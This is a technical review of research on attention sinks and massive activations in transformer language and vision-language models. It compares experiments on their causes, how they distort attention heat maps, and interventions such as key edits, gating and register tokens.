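Although massive activations lead to sinks in these models, Sun and colleagues found that a model can have one without much of the other. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design or training at a time. The table shows some results. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the actual next token.

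| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard design) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Additional normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation for queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Bounded function of each entry instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
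| Loss counted only at positions 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

The three changes to normalisation shrink the activations by a factor of 7 to 40 but leave most sinks in place. The model with the bounded function has even more sinks than the standard design. That function cannot turn different hidden states into one constant vector, so the model makes the first token a sink in some other way. Training only on late positions makes the activations about ten times as large and produces far fewer sinks. Some sinks remain, so the separation between large activations and sinks is less complete in this case.

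Larger activations do not necessarily strengthen sinks. When Sun and colleagues turned off weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the largest activation rose to 12,275 while the share of heads with a sink fell to 33.8%. They suggest that once an activation is large enough to dominate the normalised vector, further growth changes little. The number of dimensions per head mattered much more. Increasing it from 8 to 128 raised the share of heads with a sink from 4.1% to 46.0%, as one would expect if a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from the others.

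Activation size and attention received can also come apart for graph tokens.

### Why softmax attention leads to sinks

Softmax, the function that turns comparison scores into attention weights, makes the weights sum to one, so a head must distribute its full attention even where its output isn't useful. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker placed before the text. In their example, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head adds little to the hidden state unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

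Gu and colleagues tested whether sinks arise because attention weights must add up to one. They trained models of about 60 million parameters with different attention functions. With softmax, 18.2% of heads had a sink at the first token. With a sigmoid function, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, the share fell to 0.4%, and the loss was 3.70 instead of 3.73. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, so that they again added up to one, 30.2% of heads had sinks. In a model with one billion parameters, unnormalised sigmoid attention lowered the share from 45.1% to 2.5%, but the loss was slightly higher (3.10 instead of 3.07).

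Another experiment kept softmax but gave each head an additional learned key with a value vector of zero. If $s_{ij}$ is the comparison score between position $i$ and token $j$, and $s_{i*}$ the score for the additional key, the weight on a real token becomes

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(s_{i*}) + \sum_n \exp(s_{in})}$$

An additional key whose value vector is zero lets the weights on the real tokens sum to less than one. In the model trained with this key, 73.3% of heads had a sink there and none had one at the first token, while the loss stayed about the same. When Gu and colleagues replaced the zero vector with increasingly long fixed vectors, the sinks moved back to the first token. Heads evidently learn to put spare attention where it adds little to the output.

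Sun and colleagues found a similar effect when they added a gate to each head, a factor that depends on the current hidden state and can reduce the head's output. Only 6.4% of heads then had a sink, the largest activation fell to 186, and perplexity stayed at 10.1. With a gate that was the same for every input, 41.3% of heads had a sink. They conclude that sinks substitute for a gate that responds to the input.

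### Sinks as a limit on mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks help the model as a whole by keeping its hidden states distinct. Repeated attention steps mix the hidden states, which tends to make them more alike. In a deep model or a long text, this could leave the tokens hard to tell apart, a problem they call over-mixing. Attention to a sink with a short value vector adds almost nothing, so each hidden state keeps more of its own content.

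They support the proposal with a bound on how strongly the final hidden state at position $j$ can react to a small change in the input vector of token $i$:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_j^{L}}{\partial h_i^{0}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar\alpha^{\,\ell}$$

The sum runs over all paths along which information can travel from $i$ to $j$ through the $L$ layers. Each factor $\bar\alpha^{\,\ell}$ is the attention weight of one step along the path, summed over heads, plus a constant if the step stays at the same position. The constant $C$ limits how much a layer can magnify a change. If a sink receives 0.9 of a head's attention, only 0.1 is left for the other tokens, and paths that take two steps between ordinary tokens through such heads have a total weight of 0.01. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed and gives only an upper limit on the reaction.

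To check the effect in practice, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and compared the hidden states before and after. The change spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token. The attention patterns also became smoother, with weight spread over more tokens. This fits the proposal, but over-mixing may not be the only cause, because removing a token the model depends on could disturb it in other ways.

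The evidence on text length is mixed. If sinks limit mixing, models trained on longer texts should have more of them. Barbero and colleagues found this in 120-million-parameter models, each trained on 5 billion tokens, where those trained on sequences of 128 tokens had almost no sinks and those trained on longer sequences had many. But in the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun and colleagues, the maximum length mattered little. The share of heads with a sink was 42.1% with a maximum of 256 tokens and 46.0% with 4,096. The share fell sharply when only late positions counted towards the loss, although a simple version of the proposal predicts a rise, because late positions have the most context to mix.

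Sun and colleagues suggest instead that sinks help a head ignore distant tokens when nearby ones are enough. They observe that heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens. The amount of training may explain part of the conflict. Sinks grow during training, so the small models with short sequences might have developed more of them if trained for longer.

Barbero and colleagues also argue that models need sinks to learn from long contexts. But the models with sigmoid attention or gates predicted text about as well despite having few sinks, so sinks are at most necessary for models that use softmax attention and have no other way to reduce a head's output. The comparison covers only average prediction error, and Gu and colleagues leave open whether sinks improve performance on particular tasks.

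### Ranking tokens by contribution

Attention sinks receive a much larger share of the attention than they contribute to the attention output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone report that the first token receives 71% of the attention in LLaMA-3.1-8B but supplies only 14% of the attention output. They give the same figures for a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model, so one of the two entries may be an error. For the 1-billion-parameter version, the figures are 63% and 24%.

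They tested four measures of a token's importance, each of which takes more of the arithmetic into account than the one before it:

| Measure | Score of token $j$ at position $i$ |
|---|---|
| Attention | $\alpha_{ij}$ |
| Value-weighted attention | $\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert$ |
| The same, relative to the layer's output | $\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert / \lVert o_i\rVert$ |
| Contribution, ignoring its sign | $\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert\,\lvert\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)\rvert / \lVert o_i\rVert$ |

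For each head, Cunningham and Muça Cirone averaged a token's score over its own position and all later ones. They then set the projected values of the highest-scoring tokens to zero, layer by layer, and measured the rise in perplexity. In a separate test, they did the same with the lowest-scoring tokens. If the measure is good, perplexity should rise a lot in the first test and only a little in the second. They used Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, and the main test used school mathematics problems.

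Contribution did best and attention did worst for every model and at every removal rate. Including the length of the value vector improved on attention, and dividing by the length of the output helped slightly more. Including direction helped most. The order was largely the same on educational web text, with a partial exception for DeepSeek-7B when high-scoring tokens were removed. On multiple-choice and other tasks, LLaMA-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy up to a higher removal rate when tokens were dropped according to their contribution.

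A regression analysis of LLaMA-3.1-8B shows why attention is a poor predictor of the first token's contribution. Attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution for later tokens but only 8% for the first. For later tokens, attention multiplied by the cosine explained 83%. The first token's contribution depended mostly on the length and direction of its value vector, which together explained 73% of the variance without any information about attention.

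These results support contribution over the other attention-based measures, but Cunningham and Muça Cirone did not compare it with gradients or other attribution methods. They also removed value vectors inside the attention step, the same vectors used to compute the score. The test therefore evaluates the vectors at each position but does not show which input words their content comes from.

In the main test, Cunningham and Muça Cirone never removed sink tokens, which they identified by a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the beginning-of-sequence token. They reasoned that deleting sinks does disproportionate damage and would confuse a test of meaningful content. In an appendix, they allowed sinks to be removed. The models collapsed at once when the researchers chose tokens by attention, but perplexity rose more gradually when they used contribution, which ranks sinks lower.

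In the main test, more damage means a better measure, so this collapse would count in favour of attention. Cunningham and Muça Cirone instead interpret it as evidence that attention wrongly ranks sinks as the most important tokens. Their interpretation is reasonable if importance means carrying content, but the model plainly depended on the tokens that attention ranked highest. Low scores can also be misleading. Qwen3-8B has several sinks that most of the measures rank low, and it deteriorated early when the experimenters removed the lowest-scoring tokens.

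### Whether sinks suppress information

Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that a sink suppresses information as well as absorbing spare attention, the passive role it is usually given. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the value vectors of ordinary tokens point in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine of about 0.2, while the first token's value vector points slightly away from them, with a cosine of about −0.2. Many small attention weights on ordinary tokens could add up to a drift in their shared direction, which the sink's value vector would partly cancel.

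To test this, they scaled down the sink's value vector in layers 2 to 30 and left its attention weight unchanged. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank, so the sink's value affects the model's predictions, contrary to a purely passive account. But the result does not show that the opposing direction is what matters, because later layers may have come to depend on a constant vector from the sink during training. Rotating the vector while keeping its length would help distinguish the two explanations.

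Their other argument concerns the length of a head's output. If the sink has weight $\alpha$ and value $\tilde v_1$, they approximate this length as

$$\|o_i\| \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2\|\tilde v_1\|^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}$$

where $\kappa$ is the length of the average value the other tokens would supply without the sink, and $\gamma$ is the dot product of that average with the sink's value. If the sink only absorbed attention, one might expect the shortest output at $\alpha = 1$. Cunningham and Muça Cirone find it at a lower weight and attribute this to the opposing direction.

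The formula supports this argument less than they suggest. With $\|\tilde v_1\| = 0.3$, $\kappa = 1$ and a cosine of −0.2, the output is shortest at $\alpha = 0.88$. If the sink's value were perpendicular to the others, the output would be shortest at 0.92, which is also below 1. A minimum below 1 is therefore not enough to show that the sink's value opposes the others. Opposition also isn't necessary for good predictions, at least in small models. Those that Gu and colleagues trained with a zero-value key had about the same loss as the standard ones. The suppression hypothesis remains plausible for LLaMA-3.1-8B, where the opposing directions have been measured, but their function is less certain.

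### What removing a sink tests

Barbero and colleagues provide the clearest case of a model performing worse even though its input has lost no content. They trained models of 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens. Some models always saw a beginning-of-sequence marker in the first position during training, while others saw markers only at the ends of documents. They then tested the models with and without a marker in front of the text.

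| Training | Test input | Heads with a sink at the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker always first | Marker and text | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Marker always first | Text only | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| No fixed marker | Marker and text | 65.10% | 2.69 |
| No fixed marker | Text only | 65.15% | 2.70 |

Removing the fixed marker from the model trained with it raised perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. The marker was the same before every text, so it could not hold information about any particular one. The model trained without the marker predicted text equally well, so the task does not require it. Perplexity rose because the first model had learned to rely on the marker.

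Deleting a sink that had 0.9 of a head's attention also makes the remaining weights grow tenfold, so the head adds far more of the other tokens' values than later layers normally receive. Setting the sink's value to zero leaves the other weights unchanged but removes a constant vector that the model may use. In the earliest layers, it may also stop the sink from forming, because the linear map that turns the first token's hidden state towards the trigger direction acts through that token's own value.

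A small effect is also ambiguous. Barbero and colleagues trained another model with a marker before each document but not always in first position, and let tokens attend only within their own document. Removing the marker at test time lowered the share of heads with a sink from 83% to 50% but raised the loss only from 2.67 to 2.68. The first word of the text had become the sink instead. An experimenter who looked only at the loss might wrongly conclude that the model did not need a sink.

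A drop in performance after removing a token therefore shows that the model depended on the token, but not that it used information stored there. The same applies to sinks among image tokens. To test whether the model uses a token's information, researchers can leave the sinks in place and remove other tokens, or swap an ordinary first word for another that also becomes a sink. Swapping is less useful when the first token is a fixed marker. In the model trained with such a marker, an ordinary word in first position did not become a sink, so replacing the marker with a word could cause the same collapse as deleting it.

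## Image tokens that draw attention but are barely read

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures by passing both the picture and the question to a language model. A separate network, the image encoder, divides the picture into square patches and computes a vector for each. A small component called a projector then maps these vectors to the size of the language model's hidden states. The resulting image tokens come before the question in the input, and every layer processes them like word tokens.

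Each image token corresponds to a place in the picture, so an analyst can plot a text token's attention weights on the image tokens as a heat map over the picture. Analysts usually take the bright patches to show where the model "sees" while it processes that text token, as Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe in *See What You Are Told*.

Their own maps of LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose language model derives from Llama 2 7B, only partly fit this reading. For the word "bird", the patches showing the bird were bright, but so were some unrelated patches. In another picture, the same irrelevant patches were bright for both "knife" and "cup".

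This happens partly because the image comes before the question in the input. Tokens cannot attend to later positions, so the image tokens have the same hidden states and keys whatever the question is. If a key gets a high comparison score with almost any query, its patch will be bright in the attention map for almost any question.

### Masking the fixed bright patches

Kang and colleagues found that the irrelevant bright tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B had very large values in hidden dimensions 1415 and 2533, which are also the sink dimensions of Llama 2 7B. They scored each token by its largest value in a sink dimension, relative to the typical size of its own entries:

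$$\phi(x) = \max_{d\in D_{\text{sink}}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}}$$

Here $x$ is the token's hidden state, $D$ is the number of its dimensions, and $D_{\text{sink}}$ is the set of sink dimensions. An image token with a score of at least 20 counted as a visual sink token.

In the same study, using attention knockout to stop text tokens from attending to the visual sink tokens hardly changed the model's performance, whereas blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it considerably. The visual sink tokens also had shorter weighted value vectors than other image tokens, by the measure Kobayashi and colleagues proposed.

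By contrast, a language model can collapse when it loses its first token. The likely reason this did not happen here is that the first token was still there to take up the spare attention. The knockout also blocked only the direct route from the sinks to the text, so other image tokens could still attend to the sinks and pass on what they received.

Visual sink tokens are mostly background, as Kang and colleagues report, but this does little to distinguish them because most image tokens are background too. In one set of pictures, 90.5% of sink tokens lay in the background, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens. In another set, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%.

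### Image keys that match the text sink's key

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, looked for the property that turns an image token into an attention sink. They studied ten models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Gemma-4 and Pixtral families on V\*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large pictures. V\* marks the object each question is about with a box that covers 0.3% to 0.4% of the image tokens, so it is easy to tell whether a patch that draws a lot of attention is relevant.

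Let $r_j$ be the share of the question's attention to the image that goes to image token $j$. With $n$ image tokens, an even spread would give each $1/n$. Zhang and colleagues counted a token outside the box as a visual sink if it received at least 100 times that share, or $n\,r_j \ge 100$. A V\* picture has about 3,300 image tokens in Qwen3-VL, so the threshold is about 3% of the question's attention to the image.

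They called a model sink-bearing if its visual sinks held more than 15% of the in-image attention in the layer where their share was highest, excluding the first quarter of the layers. Seven models qualified: Qwen3-VL-8B and 4B, InternVL3.5-8B, Pixtral-12B and three sizes of Gemma-4. In these models, one to five sinks per picture held 24% to 81% of the in-image attention. In the other three models, the share was at most 12%.

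The language model seems to matter more than the image encoder. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same encoder but different language models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and their sinks hold 2% and 24% of the in-image attention. (Some image encoders produce conspicuous tokens of their own, which are a separate phenomenon.)

Each of these models also has a text sink, the text position that receives the most attention from the question. It is usually the first token. If image tokens become sinks in the same way, their keys should point in the same direction as the text sink's key. To test this, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average image key $\bar k$ from both keys, which removes whatever all image keys have in common, and took the cosine:

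$$\tilde c_j = \cos(k_j-\bar k,\; k_{t}-\bar k)$$

where $k_t$ is the key of the text sink. They judged the score by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sink scores higher than a randomly chosen other image token. The AUC was at least 0.99 in all seven sink-bearing models. Measures of size were less dependable. In the smallest Gemma-4 model, the AUC was 0.25 for the length of the hidden state and 0.08 for a short value vector, although both measures worked well in the Qwen3-based models. Even the cosine does not pick out individual sinks in Gemma-4, because a few of the many other tokens score higher still.

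A further experiment tested whether the direction of the key causes the attention. It covered the four sink-bearing models without a limit on how far back their layers can attend (all but Gemma-4), with 20 pictures and one layer per model. If $\hat u$ is a vector of length one in the direction of the text sink's key, the first edit removes that direction from the keys of the sinks:

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \langle k_j, \hat u\rangle\,\hat u$$

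In Qwen3-VL-8B, the edited tokens' share of the in-image attention fell from 68% to zero, while removing a random direction left it at 66%. Results were similar in Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3.5-8B, but in Pixtral-12B the share only halved, from 49% to 25%. The ordinary image keys in Pixtral point away from the text sink's key. For example, if their component along $\hat u$ is −3 and the edited tokens' component is 5, changing the 5 to 0 still leaves it well above −3. When Zhang and colleagues moved the edited tokens' component to the median of the image keys, those tokens' share fell to zero in Pixtral too.

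In the second edit, the researchers created sinks by giving the text sink's key to eight random image tokens, which had received almost no attention. These tokens then received 91% to 97% of the in-image attention. Random keys of the same length drew at most 9%, with the Pixtral control accounting for the offset of that model's keys. At these layers, a patch can therefore receive the most attention in the image regardless of what it shows.

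### How an image token becomes a sink

Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Spike*, looked for massive activations in the image tokens of 25 vision-language models. They counted a value in a sink dimension as massive if it was at least 1,000 times the median size of all entries in the layer. By this criterion, ten models formed massive activations, on 1.7% to 100% of the test pictures, and fifteen formed none.

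In those ten models, the massive activations come from the same kind of amplifier that Sun and colleagues described for the first token, but the amplifier for image tokens is usually in a later layer. In one example from Qwen3-VL-8B, the text token gets its massive activation at layer 6 and the image token at layer 16.

The image token needs the text sink, the text token with the massive activation, to develop a massive activation of its own. Between these two stages, the image token puts more than half of its attention on the text sink in most of the models. When Ngnawé and colleagues blocked this attention, the massive activation failed to appear in the image token on 75% to 100% of pictures in nine models, and on two of three pictures in the tenth. The blocked attention went to other image tokens, whose value vectors are 1.9 to 6.5 times as long as the text sink's. These vectors overwrote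 the image token's hidden state before it reached the amplifier. This fits Barbero and colleagues' proposal that attending to a sink protects a hidden state from mixing.

In the same study, Ngnawé and colleagues found a better predictor of a sink's location than whether the token comes from the background. They measured how far each image token extends in the average direction of the others, before the language model's first layer. In nine models, the token that later got the massive activation was in the lowest tenth on this measure for 43% to 97% of pictures. In one picture, two patches showed sky, but one decoded to the word "sky" and the other, which later became a sink, decoded to a repetitive pattern.

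Two nearly identical pictures can also get the same answer but have clearly different heat maps. One attack by Ngnawé and colleagues changed each colour value by at most one of its 256 levels, yet created a massive activation on 53% to 100% of the suitable pictures in eight models. In nine of the ten models, an image token with a massive activation almost always receives a large share of the attention. Across all the group's attacks, the yes-or-no answer stayed the same in at least 93% of attempts.

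Massive activations and visual sinks do not always coincide. The hidden states of Gemma-4's sinks are of fairly ordinary length. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 3.9 sinks per V\* picture but formed massive activations on only 12.7% of the pictures that Ngnawé and colleagues used. Picture size may account for some of the difference, since Zhang and colleagues found more sinks per picture in larger pictures.

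### What the sinks add to the output

For their main test, Zhang and colleagues applied the key edit in every layer except those where more than 2% of image tokens had a cosine $\tilde c_j$ above 0.5. In the other layers, they set the key's component along $\hat u$ to the median for each image token above that threshold. The edit does not change queries or value vectors.

The table shows the seven models with sinks. The second and third columns describe the unedited model at the layer with the strongest sinks. The last two columns show the effect of the edit, averaged over several layers.

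| Model | Sinks' share of in-image attention | Length of sinks' contribution relative to output | Text sink's share of question's attention | Brightest patch in target box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70% | 11% | 57% → 67% | 0% → 47% of pictures |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 13% | 54% → 68% | 0% → 41% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29% | 3% | 44% → 65% | 0% → 72% |
| Pixtral-12B | 77% | 16% | 40% → 51% | 0% → 16% |
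| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 120% | – | 1% → 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65% | 100% | – | 0% → 0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 80% | 107% | – | 0% → 0% |

In the first four models, the attention that the visual sinks lost went back to the text sink. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, and the probabilities for the first token of the answer barely changed (a Kullback-Leibler divergence of around 0.001). The heat map changed a great deal, however. Before the edit, the brightest patch was never in the target box, and afterward it was there on 16% to 72% of pictures. The target became the brightest patch because the sinks had lost attention, and it gained none itself.

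The image sinks matter so little because their value vectors are less than a tenth of the median length for image tokens. These vectors also point in roughly the same direction as the text sink's value vector, so they add little that the text sink does not already supply. Subtracting the image sinks' contribution barely changes the direction of the attention output, which keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with the original.

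Comparing the second and third columns of the table exaggerates the mismatch, because the second counts only attention within the image and the third refers to the whole output. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text sink receives 57% of the question's attention on average, which leaves at most 43% for the image. The visual sinks receive 70% of the image's share, which would be at most about 30% of all attention. That is still well above their 11% of the output, but the difference is smaller than the factor of six suggested by comparing 70% with 11%.

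The key edit is a stronger test than the knockout by Kang and colleagues because a token's key is the same for all queries, so the edit also blocks the routes through other image tokens. These four models hardly use any information in the sinks when answering V\* questions.

Those answers are single letters, and free text may be more sensitive. Ngnawé and colleagues prevented massive activations by removing the trigger direction from the input of the feed-forward network that produces them. In eight of the ten models, answers and captions stayed nearly the same. But only 13% of Pixtral-12B's captions stayed identical word for word, compared with 63% when they removed a random direction. For Molmo2-8B, the figures were 53% and 88%. Pixtral's captions scored higher after the change, so the different wording does not mean that the model lost useful information.

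Deleting the brightest patches from a finished heat map isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues deleted every patch above 100 times the even share. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the brightest remaining patch was in the target box on 20% of pictures, compared with 45% after the key edit, because weaker sinks were below the threshold and stayed in the map. In InternVL3-8B, which has hardly any sinks, 85% of the deleted patches belonged to the target, and the rate fell from 62% to 50%.

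### Why Gemma-4 is different

Most layers of Gemma-4 attend only within a sliding window, a limited stretch of preceding tokens. A V\* picture takes up about 1,080 tokens, so in these layers the question cannot reach the text before the picture, including the text sink. A few image tokens receive much of the attention instead. Their value vectors have ordinary lengths, and they dominate the attention output. (Their contribution can be longer than the whole output because other contributions partly cancel it.)

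Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by reducing the image to 261 tokens, so that the whole prompt fit in the window. In the sliding-window layers, the image's share of the question's attention fell from 51–60% to 14–19%, while 37–49% went to the text before the image. The brightest image token received a fifth to a third as much attention as before. The smaller image was also coarser, which could have contributed to the change.

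Zhang and colleagues conclude that Gemma-4, unlike the other models, reads its visual sinks. Their evidence is strong for the outputs of the layers concerned, which have a cosine of only 0.02 to 0.67 with the originals after the sinks' contribution is subtracted. The evidence about final answers is weaker. On V\*, the key edit changed Gemma-4's answer probabilities much more than the other models', with a divergence of up to 0.53, but the sinks stayed almost as bright as before, so the edit did not successfully remove them. On another benchmark, HR-Bench 4K, the same edit produced a divergence of at most 0.002 in Gemma-4, and they have not explained the difference.

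A large contribution could also be nearly the same for every picture, like the constant vector a first token supplies. Swapping the value vectors of Gemma-4's sinks between pictures would show whether their content matters.

### Differences between layers

Song and Yoo (2026), in *SAGE*, compared heat maps from different depths of a model for three prompts about the same picture. In the early and final layers, nearly the same patches were bright for all three prompts. In the middle layers, attention moved to a menu board for a question about the price of an espresso and to a clock for a question about the time. It spread out for a request to describe the scene.

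Song and Yoo took the 5% of image tokens with the most attention in each layer and measured how much these sets overlapped between prompts. A high overlap does not prove that the tokens are irrelevant, since a prominent object may matter for many questions. The top 5% also contains far more tokens than the one to five sinks that Zhang and colleagues typically found, and Song and Yoo did not test the effect of removing them.

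The target boxes in V\* provide a more direct check and mostly confirm the pattern. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the brightest patch was in the target box on 80% of pictures at the best layer, near the middle, and on none at layer 30 of 36, where the sinks are strongest. In the first quarter of the layers, the rate was at most 9% in every model. Pixtral-12B is an exception because it has one sink at a fixed position in almost every layer, and that patch is brighter than the target even in the middle layers.

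A heat map averaged over all layers mixes layers that respond to the question with layers that respond much less. A practical test shows that sinks can also distort maps from the middle layers. Zhang and colleagues used the attention in two middle layers to choose a region one third the width and height of the picture. They cropped this region from the original picture and inserted it into the model's written reasoning at the first point where the model was uncertain about the next word.

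With Qwen3-VL-8B on V\*, crops chosen from the unedited map missed the target 78% of the time, compared with 10% after the key edit. In the three models with few or no sinks, the edit made no difference or slightly lowered the hit rate.

The effect on accuracy was smaller. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 79.1% of the V\* questions correctly without a crop and gained 2.1 points with crops from the unedited map and 3.7 points with crops from the edited one. With only 191 questions, this difference could be due to chance. Over all 28 combinations of model and benchmark that allow the comparison, the average gains were 2.9 and 4.1 points.

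The crop test shows that an edited map better locates the object in question. No one removed the bright region to see whether the model's answer changed, so the test does not show that the model based its original answer on that region.

### Whether redirecting attention improves answers

If sinks hold attention that the model does not need, one might improve its answers by moving that attention to other parts of the picture. Kang and colleagues took 60% of the attention on sink tokens and divided it among the remaining image tokens in proportion to the attention these already had:

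$$\alpha'_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} + \Omega\,\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{m\in N}\alpha_{im}}, \qquad \Omega = 0.6\sum_{m\in S}\alpha_{im}$$

$S$ is the set of sink tokens and $N$ the set of image tokens that are not sinks. They did this only in heads that put at least 0.2 of their attention on the image and most of that attention on tokens in $N$. They set the threshold for "most" between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on the type of task.

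The method improved the results of all six models they tried, usually by a small amount. The table shows two of them.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 78.5 → 78.6 | 82.5 → 82.8 |
| GQA (questions that need reasoning) | 62.0 → 63.5 | 64.5 → 64.7 |
| VizWiz (questions from blind people) | 50.0 → 53.7 | 65.4 → 67.7 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 84.8 → 85.9 | 87.5 → 88.2 |
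| MMVP (fine visual differences) | 3.3 → 9.3 | 52.1 → 55.6 |

Redirecting attention in every head left LLaVA-1.5-7B unable to produce usable answers, and it scored zero on all three benchmarks tested. This suggests that the model depends on the attention that goes to sinks in at least some heads.

Zhang and colleagues tried a similar redistribution on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, once in all heads and once only in heads with more than half their attention on the image. Attention to the target rose up to 2.6-fold in Qwen3-VL-8B and two- to threefold in InternVL3.5-8B. Accuracy did not improve in either model, and the outputs changed more than they had with the key edit.

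The two studies used different models and benchmarks, and they also took attention from different places. Zhang and colleagues took it only from image tokens. In Kang and colleagues' formula, $S$ includes text sinks such as the first token. Suppose a selected head puts 0.60 of its attention on the first token, 0.10 on other text, 0.05 on visual sinks and 0.25 on the rest of the picture. The method then moves 60% of the attention on sinks (0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39) to the rest of the picture, which raises its share from 0.25 to 0.64. Only 0.03 of the attention moved comes from visual sinks. The gains may therefore come mainly from moving attention from the text sink to the picture, so they are not good evidence that visual sinks had kept the model from attending to the right patches.

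For some of these models, it is also unclear which tokens the method treated as sinks. Ngnawé and colleagues applied the threshold of $\phi \ge 20$ to their 25 models. It selected about 1% of the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model Kang and colleagues had used to illustrate it, but 83% to 100% in 21 other models, including Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B from the original study. The score compares a token's value in the sink dimensions only with that token's own entries, so it cannot distinguish exceptional tokens if nearly all tokens have raised values in those dimensions. None of the four original models they retested met their criterion for massive activations, though LLaVA-1.5-7B came close, at 877 times the median.

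Song and Yoo also changed where attention goes, but they used a separate vision model to mark the patches likely to matter. They added 5 to the comparison scores of marked patches and subtracted 2 from the scores of all others, which multiplies the attention a marked patch receives relative to an unmarked one by about 1,100. Their main results use the best layer for each benchmark, which they acknowledge gives an upper bound.

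In a stricter test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, they fixed one layer in advance. Scores rose from 44.0 to 54.6 on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in pictures, and from 57.1 to 62.3 on GQA. Other benchmarks changed little. When they marked the same number of random patches instead, the scores were 43.1 on TextVQA and 57.0 on GQA. Weakening attention to the sinks was therefore not enough, and the improvement depended on which patches the separate model had marked.

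Even this improvement is hard to judge because the starting scores were low. Kang and colleagues report higher scores for the same model without any intervention, 58.2 on TextVQA and 62.0 on GQA. The difference might come from how the questions were posed, in which case the intervention may partly have made up for a less favourable test format.

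## Image-encoder tokens that stand out and do carry content

The visual sinks described so far get their attention inside the language model. Other image tokens already stand out in the image encoder because of the size of their activations, and their hidden states hold information about the whole picture. It is less clear how much of that information a vision-language model uses.

### High-norm patches

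Most image encoders are vision transformers, in which every patch can attend to every other patch. Many add a class token, which belongs to no patch and whose final hidden state serves as a summary of the image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) investigated why the attention maps of many vision transformers have bright spots in empty background.

"Vision Transformers Need Registers" mainly studied DINOv2, a family of image encoders trained without labels. In the largest DINOv2 model, the norm (length) of the final hidden state was between 0 and 100 for most patch tokens, but above 150 for 2.37% of them. These high-norm tokens mostly lay in uniform areas, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. They began to differ from the other tokens around layer 15 of 40, and appeared only after a third of the training. Of six model sizes, only the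 three largest had them.

Darcet and colleagues used linear probes to test what the tokens store. A probe that predicted a token's position in the image was right for 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of high-norm tokens. Another probe, which reconstructed the patch's pixels, had an error of 18.4 for ordinary tokens and 25.2 for high-norm tokens. The high-norm tokens had therefore lost much of their local detail.

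To test whether individual tokens carry global information, the researchers picked one patch token at random from each image and trained a classifier to predict the image's category from that token alone. The table shows the accuracy on some of the datasets.

| Dataset | Class token | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (general objects) | 86.0% | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Aircraft | 87.3% | 17.1% | 79.1% |
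| Cars | 91.5% | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| Birds | 91.3% | 18.6% | 84.9% |
| Flowers | 99.7% | 59.5% | 99.6% |

A probe identifies the type of car in a picture far more accurately from a high-norm token, usually from the background, than from an ordinary token. On ImageNet the advantage is only about three points. Darcet and colleagues propose that a large encoder learns to recognise redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store and process global information. The probes support the claim that these tokens store global information, but do not show that the encoder later uses it. The class token also holds at least as much of this information on all five datasets.

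### Register tokens and their content

If the encoder overwrites patches because it has nowhere else to store global information, giving it separate storage should stop this. Darcet and colleagues therefore added register tokens, which start from learned vectors that are the same for every image and are left out of the encoder's output. They trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, three encoders with different training methods, with and without four registers. With registers, the high-norm patches disappeared in all three.

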